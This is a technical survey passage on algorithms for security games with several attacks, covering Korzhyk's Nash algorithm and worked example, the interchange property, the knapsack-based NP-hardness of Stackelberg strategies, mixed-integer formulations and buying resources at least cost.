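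Korzhyk describes the new algorithm as a far more complicated generalisation of ORIGAMI, which also lowers the attacker's payoff as it adds guards. ORIGAMI tracks only the coverage, but with several attacks the new algorithm must also keep adjusting the attack probabilities so that the defender still wants to add coverage where the equilibrium requires it.

At any moment each target is in one of six states.

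| State | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | ignores it | leaves it unguarded |
| Newly attacked | is indifferent to hitting it | leaves it unguarded |
| Pending | hits it for certain | has not finished covering it |
| Active | is indifferent to hitting it | is indifferent to guarding it |
| Saturated | is indifferent to hitting it | covers it fully |
| Done | hits it for certain | covers it fully |

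The algorithm proceeds in phases, and each phase makes one kind of change until some target changes state. Two kinds of phase use up guards:

- If a guard at some pending target is worth exactly φ, the algorithm adds coverage there.
- Otherwise, if nothing stands in the way, it adds coverage to all the active targets at once, at rates that keep the attacker's payoffs from them equal. This lowers θ.

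What can stand in the way is a newly attacked target. It is unguarded and pays the attacker exactly θ, so if the active targets got more coverage, the attacker would strictly prefer it to them and the equilibrium would break. The algorithm first moves attack probability from the active targets to the new one, at rates that keep a guard equally valuable at every active target. This lowers φ, because a guard is worth less at the active targets once the attacker hits them less often. The phase ends as soon as one of three things happens:

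- The attacker hits the new target for certain, so that a strict preference for it no longer changes anything.
- A guard at the new target becomes worth φ, so that the target can become active itself.
- A guard at some pending target becomes worth φ, so that the next coverage goes there.

Saturated targets cause a similar problem. The defender cannot add coverage to a target that is already guarded all the time, so the attacker's payoff from it stays the same while the payoffs from the active targets fall. The algorithm therefore moves attack probability to the saturated target before lowering θ further. A fifth kind of phase lowers φ without changing either strategy.

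If every target that the attacker might hit reaches full coverage, extra guards don't help, so the algorithm places the remaining guards arbitrarily and stops.

### The dissertation's example

Korzhyk illustrates the algorithm with four targets, three guards and two attacks.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, unguarded | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker, guarded | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
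| Defender's gain from a guard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

With no guards, the attacker hits targets 1 and 2. Guarding target 1 is worth 1 to the defender and guarding target 2 is worth 2, so the algorithm covers target 2 first. A third of a guard lowers the attacker's payoff there from 4 to 3, the same as at target 3 unguarded. Any more coverage would send the attacker to target 3, so before adding more, the algorithm shifts two fifths of an attack from target 2 to target 3. A guard is then worth 6/5 at either target 2 or target 3 (2 × 3/5 and 3 × 2/5), and the defender can cover both.

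The next table shows the position at the start, after each later shift of attacks, and at the end.

| Guards used | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Attack probabilities of targets 1 to 4 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 0, 0 | 1, 3/5, 2/5, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 2 |
| 1.6 | 3/5, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11, 1 | 2 |
| 2.47 | 4/5, 1, 2/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 1 | 1 |
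| 2.97 | 4/5, 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 3/10, 1, 1/10, 3/5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.806, 1, 0.677, 0.516 | 3/10, 1, 1/10, 3/5 | 0.968 |

The attacker gains most from target 1, yet the defender leaves it uncovered until coverage equal to one full guard is in use on other targets. A guard at target 1 gains the defender only 1, so it becomes worthwhile only when attacks on targets 2 and 3 have become unlikely enough. By 1.6 guards, the attacker has switched to target 4, which was neither attacked nor guarded at the beginning. A guard there gains the defender so little that the defender does not start covering it immediately, even when an attack on it is certain.

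Target 2 becomes saturated when the defender has used about 2.47 guards. Attacking it still gives the attacker a payoff of 1 when a guard is present, so attacks return to target 2 as the payoffs from the other targets approach 1 and then fall below it. In the final equilibrium, the attacker always attacks target 2, even though it is always guarded. The second attack goes to target 1, 3 or 4 with probabilities 3/10, 1/10 and 3/5.

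These last three probabilities are inversely proportional to the defender's gains of 1, 3 and 0.5, so a guard is worth 0.3 at each of the three targets. The attacker hits target 4 most often of the three, though it is the least valuable of all. In equilibrium, the attack probabilities must keep the defender indifferent about which of the three to guard, so attacks are more likely where a guard gains less.

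Each row of the table also gives an equilibrium of the game with that row's number of guards, so a single run solves the game for every smaller number of guards. A planner could use this to see where one more guard would go.

### Running time

For the proof, Korzhyk splits the pending state in two, depending on whether a guard at the target is worth less than φ or exactly φ. He puts the resulting seven states in this order: untouched, newly attacked, pending below φ, pending at φ, active, saturated, done. Targets can skip states but never go back. Since every phase but the last moves at least one target forward, and no target can move more than six times, there are at most 6n phases. The example takes 11 phases, below its limit of 24.

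During a phase, every quantity changes at a known rate, so the algorithm can calculate when each target would next change state and jump straight to the earliest of these moments. It examines each target once per phase, which takes time proportional to n, so the total time is proportional to n². With 300 targets, there are at most 1,800 phases, and the algorithm examines 300 targets in each. The number of steps does not depend on how many digits the payoffs have, and the algorithm needs no LP solver.

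Korzhyk tested an implementation of the algorithm on random games with up to about 300 targets and equal numbers of guards and attacks, from 10 to 70 of each. For each target, he drew the attacker's unguarded payoff and the defender's guarded payoff from the whole numbers between 1 and 100, then drew each player's other payoff from the whole numbers between zero and one less than the first. The running times, each averaged over 20 games, stayed below a second and grew roughly with the square of the number of targets. The program confirmed that every pair of strategies it returned was an equilibrium.

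For comparison, he timed how long a computer takes just to write out the payoff table for ten guards and ten attacks. With only 20 targets, that table has 184,756 rows and as many columns, or about 34 billion cells. This is a weak baseline because nobody would solve a large security game that way, but the guarantee of quadratic time does not depend on the experiment.

The algorithm relies on identical guards. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, call it complicated and point out that it works only if the defender can protect any set of targets up to a given size. Korzhyk left open whether it extends to guards or attackers with different abilities, or to restricted settings with schedules. The 2010 hardness results already rule out a polynomial-time extension to arbitrary schedules of three or more targets, unless P equals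 NP. A similar algorithm exists for a single attack by one of several types of attacker, but according to Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, it is still unknown whether that algorithm always runs in polynomial time.

### Choosing among several equilibria

A game can have many Nash equilibria, and the algorithm returns one. This would be a serious drawback if the attacker might be playing a different one. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. In one equilibrium the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, and in another the roles are reversed. If each driver picks the equilibrium in which the other swerves, they crash.

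Security games with several attacks do not have this problem. Korzhyk and his co-authors proved that these games have the interchange property: if each side plays its strategy from some equilibrium, the two strategies form an equilibrium, even if they come from different equilibria. Korzhyk and colleagues had already proved this for a large class of games with one attack.

The main step of the proof shows that no target can differ in both coverage and attack probability between two equilibria, E and F. Suppose some target had less coverage and a lower attack probability in F.

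1. The attacker sometimes hits this target in E, so it pays at least E's θ there. The attacker does not always hit it in F, so it pays at most F's θ there. With less coverage it pays more in F, so θ must be higher in F.
2. The attack probabilities add up to L in both equilibria, so some other target has a higher attack probability in F. It pays at least θ in F and at most θ in E. Because θ is higher in F, the target pays more in F and must have less coverage there.
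3. At this second target, a guard is worth more in F because the attacks are more frequent, and yet the target has less coverage. By the argument of step 1, applied to the defender, φ must also be higher in F.
4. Coverage adds up to m in both equilibria, so some third target has more coverage in F. A guard there must be worth more in F than in E, which means that the attacker hits it more often.

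The third target has more coverage and more attacks in F than in E. Exchanging E and F in step 1 therefore shows that θ is higher in E, which contradicts the original step 1. If the first target has less coverage but more attacks, or more coverage but fewer attacks, the same chain of steps leads to a contradiction from a different starting point.

It follows that wherever coverage differs between E and F, the attack probability is the same in both, and so is the value of a guard. Suppose one target has more coverage in F and another has less. In E, the defender could have moved coverage from the second target to the first but would have gained nothing. In F, the defender could have moved it back, also without gain. A guard must therefore be worth the same at both targets. Against E's attacks, switching from E's coverage to F's only moves guards between targets where they are worth the same,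 so F's coverage is also a best response. The same argument applies to the attacker with the roles reversed.

In the example, for instance, with exactly one guard, the coverage (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0) forms an equilibrium with the attack probabilities (1, 3/5, 2/5, 0), with (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and with every mixture of the two. The defender's coverage is the same in all these equilibria, so it does not matter which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

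Unlike in a zero-sum game, some equilibria may be better for the defender than others even though they are interchangeable, because the defender's payoff may depend on which equilibrium strategy the attacker plays. But the defender's choice among its own equilibrium strategies does not affect that payoff, so it can safely use whichever one the algorithm returns. Whether a real attacker plays any equilibrium strategy is a separate question, which Korzhyk and colleagues deliberately left aside when they compared Stackelberg and Nash strategies.

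### Seven types of equilibrium

The 2011 algorithm finds an equilibrium by following a path to it. Clanin and Bhattacharya pointed out in *Additive Security Games* that this shows little about what equilibria look like in general. They began with the equilibria themselves, sorting the targets into nine groups by how often the attacker hits them and how often the defender covers them. Most of these groups roughly match the states of the 2011 algorithm.

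| | No coverage | Partial coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attacked | untouched | spare guards | spare guards |
| Sometimes attacked | newly attacked | active | saturated |
| Always attacked | pending | pending | done |

The defender guards an unattacked target only if every attacked target already has full coverage. This situation is one of the seven types, and it requires more guards than attacks. In this situation, the 2011 algorithm places its remaining guards arbitrarily.

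The other six types have no spare guards and differ in which borderline groups contain a target. A newly attacked target must give the attacker exactly θ when unguarded, and a saturated target must give exactly θ when guarded. The gain from a guard must be exactly φ at a target that the attacker always hits and the defender partly covers. If no two targets have the same payoffs or the same gain from a guard, each of these groups has at most one member, and the newly attacked and saturated groups cannot both contain a target, which leaves six combinations.

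| | No newly attacked or saturated target | One newly attacked target | One saturated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No always-attacked target with partial coverage | one equilibrium | a continuous range | a continuous range |
| One always-attacked target with partial coverage | a continuous range | one equilibrium | one equilibrium |

Counting unknowns explains the pattern. Coverage must add up to m and attack probabilities to L, which gives two equations. If all three borderline groups are empty, the only unknowns are θ and φ, and the two equations fix them. A newly attacked target fixes θ at its own unguarded payoff, but its attack probability is a new unknown. The attack equation then has two unknowns, φ and this probability, so it has a range of solutions. The coverage equation has no unknowns and can hold only by coincidence. If there is also an always-attacked target with partial coverage,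 it fixes φ and its coverage becomes an unknown in the coverage equation, so each equation has exactly one unknown.

The example with one guard is such a coincidence. The attacker's payoff from target 4 is 2 when it is unguarded, and one guard is exactly enough to lower the payoffs from targets 2 and 3 to 2 each. The paper's claim that an equilibrium of the first type is always the only one therefore needs an exception. At one end of this range, target 4 is attacked with probability zero, so the equilibrium is of the first type but not unique. Such coincidences can also occur with one attack. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that with identical guards and one attack, both sides' Nash strategies are unique unless the attacker's best payoff happens to equal the payoff from some target when it is guarded or unguarded.

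If all the partly covered targets are active, the thresholds have simple formulas. Let m′ and L′ be the guards and attacks that remain for the active targets after the defender and the attacker have dealt with all the others. Then

θ = (Σ A(t)/(A(t) − A′(t)) − m′) / Σ 1/(A(t) − A′(t))

φ = L′ / Σ 1/(D′(t) − D(t)),

where the sums run over the active targets only. In the dissertation's final equilibrium, targets 1, 3 and 4 are active, and target 2 takes up one guard and one attack. This leaves m′ = 2 and L′ = 1. The first formula gives (3 − 2)/(1/5 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 30/31, or 0.968, and the second gives 1/(1 + 1/3 + 2) = 0.3. Both agree with the result of the eleven phases. The coverage of each active target then follows as (A(t) − θ)/(A(t) − A′(t)), and its attack probability as φ/(D′(t) − D(t)).

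A solver can use the formulas only once the targets are divided into groups. Trying every division would take exponential time, but the equilibrium conditions determine most of it. The untouched targets are those with the lowest unguarded payoffs for the attacker. Among the rest, the targets that are always attacked but never guarded are those where a guard would help the defender least, and the targets that are always attacked and always guarded are those where the attacker's payoff against a guard is highest. So the solver only has to try every possible size for these three groups with each of the six types, and check whether the resulting probabilities satisfy the threshold conditions.

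Three sizes that each range up to n give about n³ combinations. Clanin and Bhattacharya state the running time as O(n³), meaning it grows no faster than the cube of n. This is slower than the 2011 algorithm, so the advantage of their method is its formulas, which they also use to study how a defender might change the attacker's payoffs.

If a guard reduces both sides' payoffs at a target to zero, only five types of equilibrium remain and the running time drops to O(n²). The attacker has no reason to hit a fully covered target when another target offers a positive payoff. In four of the five types, therefore, no target is both fully covered and always attacked, so the algorithm tries one fewer group size. In the fifth, every target is either fully covered or unguarded and certain to be attacked, and a direct calculation determines whether such an equilibrium exists.

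### If the attacker is watching after all

A defender may compute a Nash strategy in the mistaken belief that the patrols are secret. An attacker who sees the coverage has no reason to stop playing the equilibrium strategy, which is still a best response. But every other way of breaking the ties at θ is also a best response, and the attacker may choose any of them. Conitzer explains that, in games in general, the defender gets at least the Nash payoff if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The same is true if the defender can change strategy slightly to make the favourable choice strictly better for the attacker.

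Suppose that in the four-target example the defender loses nothing when a guard is present, and loses 1, 2, 3 or 0.5 from an unguarded attack on targets 1 to 4 respectively. In equilibrium the defender's expected loss is 0.30. If the attacker observes the coverage, the first attack still goes to target 2, where it does no harm, and the second can go to any of the other three. The defender's expected loss is then 0.19 if the second attack goes to target 1, 0.24 for target 4 and 0.97 for target 3. An attacker who breaks ties against the defender could therefore more than triple the equilibrium loss. The defender can prevent this by moving a little coverage away from target 1. The attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and the expected loss is only slightly above 0.19, which is less than in equilibrium.

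Even with small adjustments of this kind, a Nash strategy can do much worse than the best commitment, by about 7.5 points in the three-target game.

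## 2011: why the optimal Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard

If the attacker can watch the patrols, the defender can often do better than a Nash strategy by using guards as a deterrent. With several attacks, the defender has to decide which targets to steer the attacker away from, and the number of choices grows exponentially. In the same 2011 paper that gave the fast Nash algorithm, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the optimal Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard to compute. The proof, which Korzhyk sketches in his dissertation, turns any knapsack problem into a security game with a single guard.

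### From a knapsack to a game

The knapsack problem has k items, where item i has weight w(i) and value v(i). We can scale the weights so that the knapsack's limit is 1, and leave out any item that weighs more than 1. The question is whether some set of items has a total weight of at most 1 and a total value of at least V.

The corresponding game has 2k targets, one guard and k attacks. Half of the targets are real and stand for the items, and the other half are dummies.

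| | Attacker, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Defender, guarded or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target i | w(i) | w(i) − 1 | −v(i) |
| Dummy target | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If real target i has coverage c(i), an attack on it gives the attacker

a(i) = c(i)·(w(i) − 1) + (1 − c(i))·w(i) = w(i) − c(i).

The attacker compares this with the zero payoff from a dummy. There are as many dummies as attacks, so the attacker never has to hit a real target. While c(i) is below w(i), the real target has a higher payoff than a dummy and the attacker hits it for certain. When c(i) reaches w(i), the attacker is indifferent and chooses the dummy under the tie-breaking rule, which saves the defender v(i).

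Coverage below w(i) achieves nothing, because it doesn't stop the attack and a guard doesn't reduce the defender's loss when the target is attacked. Coverage above w(i) is wasted. Protecting target i therefore uses exactly w(i) of the guard's time, out of a total of 1, and saves v(i). The defender has to choose which targets to protect, as in the knapsack problem.

If items worth at least V in total fit into the knapsack, the defender can cover each corresponding target with probability w(i) and lose at most Σ v(i) − V. Conversely, if some strategy limits the loss to Σ v(i) − V, the targets the attacker does not attack are worth at least V, and each has coverage of at least w(i). Their weights add up to at most 1, so the corresponding items fit. A fast algorithm for the defender's best strategy would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly.

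### An example with three real targets

Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the losses are 10, 8 and 7. The attacker has three attacks, and there are three dummies.

| Targets to protect | Coverage needed | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 15 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.1 | not possible |
| 1 and 2 | 1.1 | not possible |
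| All three | 1.6 | not possible |

The best strategy is to guard targets 2 and 3 half the time each and leave target 1 unguarded, although target 1 is the most valuable. A planner who ranked the targets by loss per unit of coverage would start with target 1, at 10/0.6 or about 16.7, ahead of target 2 at 16 and target 3 at 14. The remaining 0.4 of the guard's time is not enough for either of the others, so the loss is 15.

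Spreading the guard across all three real targets is even worse. Coverage of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 lowers the attacker's payoff at each to 0.2, which is still higher than the payoff at a dummy, so the attacker hits all three and the defender loses 25. Small errors can also increase the loss sharply. If target 3 gets coverage of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the attacker returns to it and the loss rises from 10 to 17.

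All three strategies, including the even split, are minimax strategies. The attacker's total payoff is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 however the defender divides the guard's time, as long as no real target gets more coverage than its weight and no time goes to dummies. Minimising the attacker's payoff therefore does not help the defender choose between a loss of 10 and a loss of 25.

### Making the guard useful

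The model requires a guard to reduce the defender's loss at a target, but in the proof's game a guard does not do this at the real targets or the dummies. At the dummies, a guard doesn't hurt the attacker either. Korzhyk notes that adjusting the payoffs by a small amount ε makes the game fit the model and keeps the reduction valid.

If the losses are whole numbers and a guard at an attacked target saves the defender ε, then any ε below 1 is small enough. There is only one guard, so all the coverage together saves at most ε on average, whereas failing to reach a knapsack value of V increases the defender's loss by at least 1. The answer to the knapsack question therefore stays the same. It also stays the same if a guard at a dummy lowers the attacker's payoff slightly below zero, since the defender gains nothing by making dummies less attractive.

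The repaired game also shows how the Nash problem can be easy while the Stackelberg problem is hard. Suppose the attacker always hits all three real targets. A guard is then worth ε at each of them and nothing at a dummy, so the defender is indifferent between all ways of dividing the guard's time among the real targets. As long as no real target has more coverage than its weight, the attacker has no reason to switch to a dummy. Every such division is therefore a Nash strategy, including the even split and the optimal Stackelberg strategy. None of the papers discussed here makes this point, but it follows from the two threshold conditions for a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm can quickly find one of these strategies, but finding the one that works best against an attacker who observes the defender's strategy means solving the knapsack problem.

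### What the theorem covers

The problem is NP-hard even if the defender has only one guard, who can stand at any single target. But the number of attacks is part of the input and grows with the number of items, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method for two or three attacks.

The proof shows only weak NP-hardness, because the knapsack problem is weakly NP-hard. If every weight in the example's game is a multiple of 0.1, a table with 11 columns is enough to find the best set. Every guard here covers a single target, and the difficulty comes from the payoffs, unlike in the 2010 hardness results, where it came from fitting schedules together.

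The theorem is also limited to general-sum games, since one LP solves the zero-sum game for any number of attacks. But the problem is hard even when the two sides value the targets similarly. Knapsack is still NP-hard when every item's value equals its weight, and the question is then whether some of the items fill the knapsack exactly. In the corresponding game, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains from an unguarded attack. The game isn't zero-sum only because guarding an attacked target lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 without raising the defender's. If it also raised the defender's payoff by 1, every division of the guard's time in the example would be equally good, and there would be no set of targets to choose.

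The hardness also depends on the rule that a second attack on the same target adds nothing. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, studied a more general model in which players assign amounts of a resource to sites. They proved that the defender's problem takes polynomial time if there is one attacker who can put everything on a single site. In a security game, this would mean that all the attacks could hit the same target and each would count in full. The attacker could then do no better than to send them all to the target with the highest payoff, so one LP for each target would be enough. In the standard model the attacks must spread out, and the defender has to consider sets of targets. (With several possible types of attacker, Li and colleagues proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard even if each has a single attack, which rules out pseudopolynomial algorithms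 unless P equals NP.)

### A few attacks

When there are only a few attacks, the method of solving one LP for each set of targets is still practical. With a threshold θ, the LP for a set S of L targets is:

- maximise Σ d(t) over the targets in S,
- subject to a(t) ≥ θ for every target in S,
- and a(t) ≤ θ for every target outside S,
- with every c(t) between 0 and 1, and Σ c(t) ≤ m.

The solver sets θ along with the coverage, which avoids comparing every target in S with every target outside S. With 20 targets and three attacks, it needs 20 comparisons instead of 51.

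The three-target game from the section on Stackelberg and Nash strategies has three sets to try. The LP for targets 2 and 3 gives the optimal strategy found in that section, with a payoff of −5 for the defender. The other two LPs give at most −12.5.

The number of LPs is the number of ways to choose L targets out of n.

| | 2 attacks | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 | 184,756 |
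| 50 targets | 1,225 | 19,600 | 2.1 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 targets | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ |

A computer that solves a thousand of these LPs per second would need about a second for 20 targets and three attacks, but nearly 550 years for 100 targets and ten attacks. If the number of attacks c is fixed, the number of LPs grows no faster than n to the power c, which is polynomial in the number of targets n. Doubling the number of targets multiplies the work by about 8 for three attacks and by about 1,000 or more for ten.

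*Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* proved a more general version of this result in 2017. When the number of attacks is bounded by a constant, the optimal Stackelberg strategy can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the defender has a polynomial-time best-response oracle, a procedure that finds the defender's best deployment against a given mix of attacks. Under additive utility, each target has a fixed weight, and the oracle finds the deployment that covers the most total weight. With m identical guards, it picks the m heaviest targets. The result also applies to guards with different abilities or schedules, as long as the oracle still runs in polynomial time.

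Enumeration also works when the attacker can hit nearly all the targets, because choosing 17 targets out of 20 is the same as choosing three to spare. The number of sets is largest when the attacker can hit about half of the targets.

### A mixed-integer program for any number of attacks

When there are too many sets to list, a mixed-integer program can search among them without solving an LP for each. The natural starting point is ERASER, the program Kiekintveld and colleagues used for games with one attack. *Playing Stackelberg security games in perfect formulations* (Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form of it. Each target has a variable q(t) that is 1 if the attacker hits it and 0 otherwise, and these variables sum to 1. Another variable is the attacker's best payoff, which must equal a(t) at the attacked target.

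None of the papers discussed here writes out a version for several attacks, but one can derive it from ERASER. The variables q(t) now add up to L. Attacked targets may give the attacker different payoffs, so a threshold θ replaces the single best payoff. The defender's payoff at an attacked target depends on the product of q(t) and c(t), which is not linear, so a further variable y(t) takes its place. The program is:

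- maximise Σ [D(t)·q(t) + (D′(t) − D(t))·y(t)],
- subject to y(t) ≤ c(t) and y(t) ≤ q(t) for every target t,
- and θ − M·(1 − q(t)) ≤ a(t) ≤ θ + M·q(t) for every target t,
- with every q(t) equal to 0 or 1, and Σ q(t) = L,
- and with every c(t) between 0 and 1, and Σ c(t) ≤ m.

If q(t) is 0, y(t) can be at most 0 and the target contributes nothing to the objective. If q(t) is 1, y(t) rises to c(t), because a guard helps the defender, and the target contributes d(t). M is a number large enough to make a constraint hold automatically when it should not apply. An attacked target must give the attacker at least θ and any other target at most θ, so the attacker's choice is always a best response. The program has 3n + 1 variables, of which n must be 0 or 1, and its size barely depends on the number of attacks. For guards with schedules, the last constraint can be replaced by a description of the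 coverage probabilities that the guards can deliver.

Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first let each q(t) take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the program into an LP whose optimum is at least as good as the true one. They then pick a fractional q(t), try 0 and 1 separately, and discard any branch whose LP optimum is no better than the best 0/1 solution found so far. The number of branches is exponential in the worst case, but solvers can discard most of them if the LPs give bounds close to the true optimum.

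The choice of M has a large effect on these bounds. In the example with losses of 10, 8 and 7, the true minimum loss is 10. The first LP gives a lower bound on this loss:

| Choice of M | Lower bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 |
| 1.1, the full range of the attacker's payoffs | 1.9 |
| A separate value for each constraint | 4.2 |
| Separate values, with θ also fixed at 0 | 8.6 |

With a large M, even a tiny fractional q(t) satisfies the constraint on an attractive target, so an LP solution can have the attacker almost never hitting it. The separate values come from bounding θ, which can always be set to the attacker's Lth-highest payoff under the chosen coverage. θ therefore lies between the Lth-highest payoff when every target is guarded and the Lth-highest when none is, here 0 and 0.5. Each target's M then only has to cover the gap between that target's payoffs and this range.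 The range can also settle some of the attacker's choices in advance, because a target whose payoff is above the range even when guarded is always attacked, and one whose payoff is below it even when unguarded never is.

Work on one-attack games has tightened these constraints further. Bustamante-Faúndez, Bucarey and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-and-price with novel cuts, and a new Stackelberg Security Game*, replaced the single M in each constraint with a sum in which every other target has its own coefficient. Their solver was about twice as fast as one with the standard constraints. The improvement does not carry over directly to several attacks, because the proof requires that exactly one q(t) equals 1 for each attacker. Their 2024 model, like the 2023 one, allows several possible attackers but assumes that each hits only one target.

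For one attack by a single type of attacker, there is a formulation whose LP relaxation gives the optimum, so the solver never has to branch. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues credit it to Casorrán and others. With several attacks, the NP-hardness result means that no such formulation can be both exact and possible to write down and solve in polynomial time, unless P equals NP.

### What remains once the threshold is fixed

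Fixing θ leaves a choice much like packing a knapsack, as the following derivation shows. As in ORIGAMI, bringing the attacker's payoff at target t down to θ takes a coverage of

r(t) = (A(t) − θ) / (A(t) − A′(t)),

or none if A(t) is already at or below θ. For each target, the defender has two options:

- Turn the attacker away. This uses r(t) of coverage and gives the defender a payoff of 0. It is impossible if r(t) is greater than 1.
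- Accept an attack. The coverage can then be anything from 0 up to r(t), or up to 1 if r(t) is larger, and the defender gets d(t). This is possible only if A(t) is at least θ.

The defender must accept exactly L attacks and use at most m guards in total. The hard part is choosing which targets to protect from attack altogether. After that, the defender can easily assign any leftover coverage, giving it first to the attacked target where a guard helps most, up to that target's limit, then to the next, and so on.

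The defender still has to choose the threshold θ. A higher threshold reduces the coverage needed to deter an attack, but it also reduces the coverage that attacked targets can have. In the three-target game, a threshold of 1.6 requires coverage of 0.7 on target 1, which leaves 0.3 for targets 2 and 3 together and gives the defender −5.1. At a threshold of 1.8, target 1 needs only 0.6, but targets 2 and 3 can each have at most 0.1, since more would shift an attack to target 1, and the defender gets −5.4. The best threshold is 5/3, where the guard has just enough time to deter the attack on target 1 and give the other two targets the most coverage they can have.

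### Small numbers and approximate answers

Korzhyk reports in a footnote that he and his co-authors found a pseudopolynomial algorithm for the special case in which guarding an attacked target does not change the defender's payoff there, but the dissertation does not present the algorithm. The derivation above suggests one way to construct such an algorithm, which may differ from theirs.

In this special case there is no reason to cover a target where the defender accepts an attack. The only effect of a higher threshold is therefore to make deterrence cheaper, until θ reaches the lowest unguarded payoff among the attacked targets. So the best θ is always one of the n values A(t), and the algorithm can try each in turn:

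1. Go through the targets one at a time, either accepting an attack or turning the attacker away.
2. For every number of attacks accepted so far and every total defender payoff so far, record the least coverage that achieves this combination.
3. At the end, find the highest total payoff that has exactly L attacks and needs no more than m guards.

In the example, the possible thresholds are 0.6, 0.5 and 0. At 0.6, only target 1 is valuable enough for the attacker to hit, which is too few targets for three attacks. At 0.5, the attacker hits all three real targets and the defender loses 25 without using the guard. At 0, the table contains the solution in which the defender protects targets 2 and 3 and loses 10.

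The table stays small if the defender's payoffs are small whole numbers. With 50 targets, ten attacks and losses of up to 100, it has about 11,000 entries. Updating it for each target at each of 50 thresholds takes about 28 million steps, while enumeration would require solving ten billion LPs. The attacker's payoffs can have many digits without enlarging the table, because coverage is stored in the entries and doesn't need a column for each possible amount.

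A similar method works for the general game if a nearly optimal strategy is good enough, although this too is a derivation and not a published result. The best θ may now lie between the attacker's payoffs, so the algorithm tries a fine grid of values that includes every A(t). Moving θ up from its best value to the next grid point does not increase the coverage needed to turn the attacker away, and every attacked target still gives the attacker a high enough payoff when unguarded. The defender only needs to remove a little coverage from some attacked targets. The algorithm also rounds the defender's payoff at each attacked target down to a multiple of some small amount, so that the table stays finite. With whole-number payoffs of moderate size, this comes within any chosen margin of the optimum in time polynomial in the number of targets, the size of the payoffs and the inverse of the margin.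 Whether the exact problem has a pseudopolynomial algorithm remains open, since the payoffs of two strategies may differ by less than any practical margin.

In the game from the proof, the loss that the defender prevents equals the value of the knapsack. The better of the greedy choice and the single most valuable target therefore prevents at least half of the loss that the best strategy would prevent, but the remaining loss can still be many times the minimum. If the total at risk is 100 and the best strategy prevents 98, a method that prevents 49 satisfies this guarantee but leaves a loss of 51 instead of 2.

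A limited search of later work found no published approximation algorithm for the general problem with several attacks, and no proof that it is strongly NP-hard. In 2022, Clanin and Bhattacharya adapted the knapsack reduction to a defender who can alter the attacker's payoffs, and they too proved only weak NP-hardness.

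## 2011: buying resources at the lowest cost

In every game so far, the defender has had a fixed number of guards. In *Approximation Algorithm for Security Games with Costly Resources*, Bhattacharya, Conitzer and Munagala (2011) had the defender buy guards instead. (Sayan Bhattacharya is not the Bhattacharya who worked on additive utility with Emadi and Clanin.) They argued that fixing the number of guards prevents approximation algorithms from being used effectively, because a slight change in the defender's plan can change the defender's payoff enormously.

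### Why an almost optimal plan can fail

Suppose an airport has two terminals, a car park and one guard, and the attacker can attack one of the three places. The defender loses 100 if a terminal is attacked, even if the guard is there, because the guard only catches the attacker afterwards. The defender loses 1 if the car park is attacked. The attacker gets 2 from an unguarded terminal, 1.01 from an unguarded car park and nothing from any place with a guard.

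If the guard spends half the time at each terminal, the attacker expects 1 from a terminal and 1.01 from the car park, so the attacker chooses the car park and the defender loses 1. If the coverage of one terminal falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the attacker expects 1.02 from that terminal and attacks it instead, and the defender loses 100. An algorithm that computes every coverage probability to within 2% can therefore make the defender's loss a hundred times larger.

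This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where the defender's loss is the attacker's gain. The same fall in coverage would raise the loss only from 1.01 to 1.02. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) developed approximation algorithms with proven guarantees for zero-sum games with a fixed stock, including air marshal scheduling and passenger screening. The algorithms ran up to 1,000 times faster than exact methods, with a 5% loss in solution quality.

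Even in general-sum games, the objection applies mainly to algorithms that approximate the coverage. An algorithm that computes where the attacker will strike can still approximate the defender's payoff, as the grid method in the previous section does.

### Turning a payoff cap into coverage requirements

Bhattacharya, Conitzer and Munagala studied a different problem, in which the defender must buy resources at the lowest total cost that lets it defend every target with at least a certain probability. The defender pays once and then randomises how it deploys those resources, whereas in later models the budget limits each day's deployment.

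The required probabilities can come from a cap on the attacker's payoff. If no target may be worth more than v to the attacker, target t needs a coverage of at least

r(t) = (A(t) − v) / (A(t) − A′(t)),

or none if A(t) is already at or below v. This is the formula that Kiekintveld and colleagues used in ORIGAMI. There the number of guards was fixed and the cap was the result, while here the cap is fixed and the number of guards is the result.

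In the earlier example of three targets worth 6, 4 and 2 to the attacker, a cap of 2 requires coverage of 2/3, 1/2 and 0. This adds up to 7/6 of a guard, so the defender must buy two. If the guards are identical and can each stand anywhere, the defender only needs to add up the required coverage and round up, because m guards can deliver any set of coverage probabilities that adds up to at most m. A cap is impossible at any price if some target is worth more than the cap to the attacker even when guarded.

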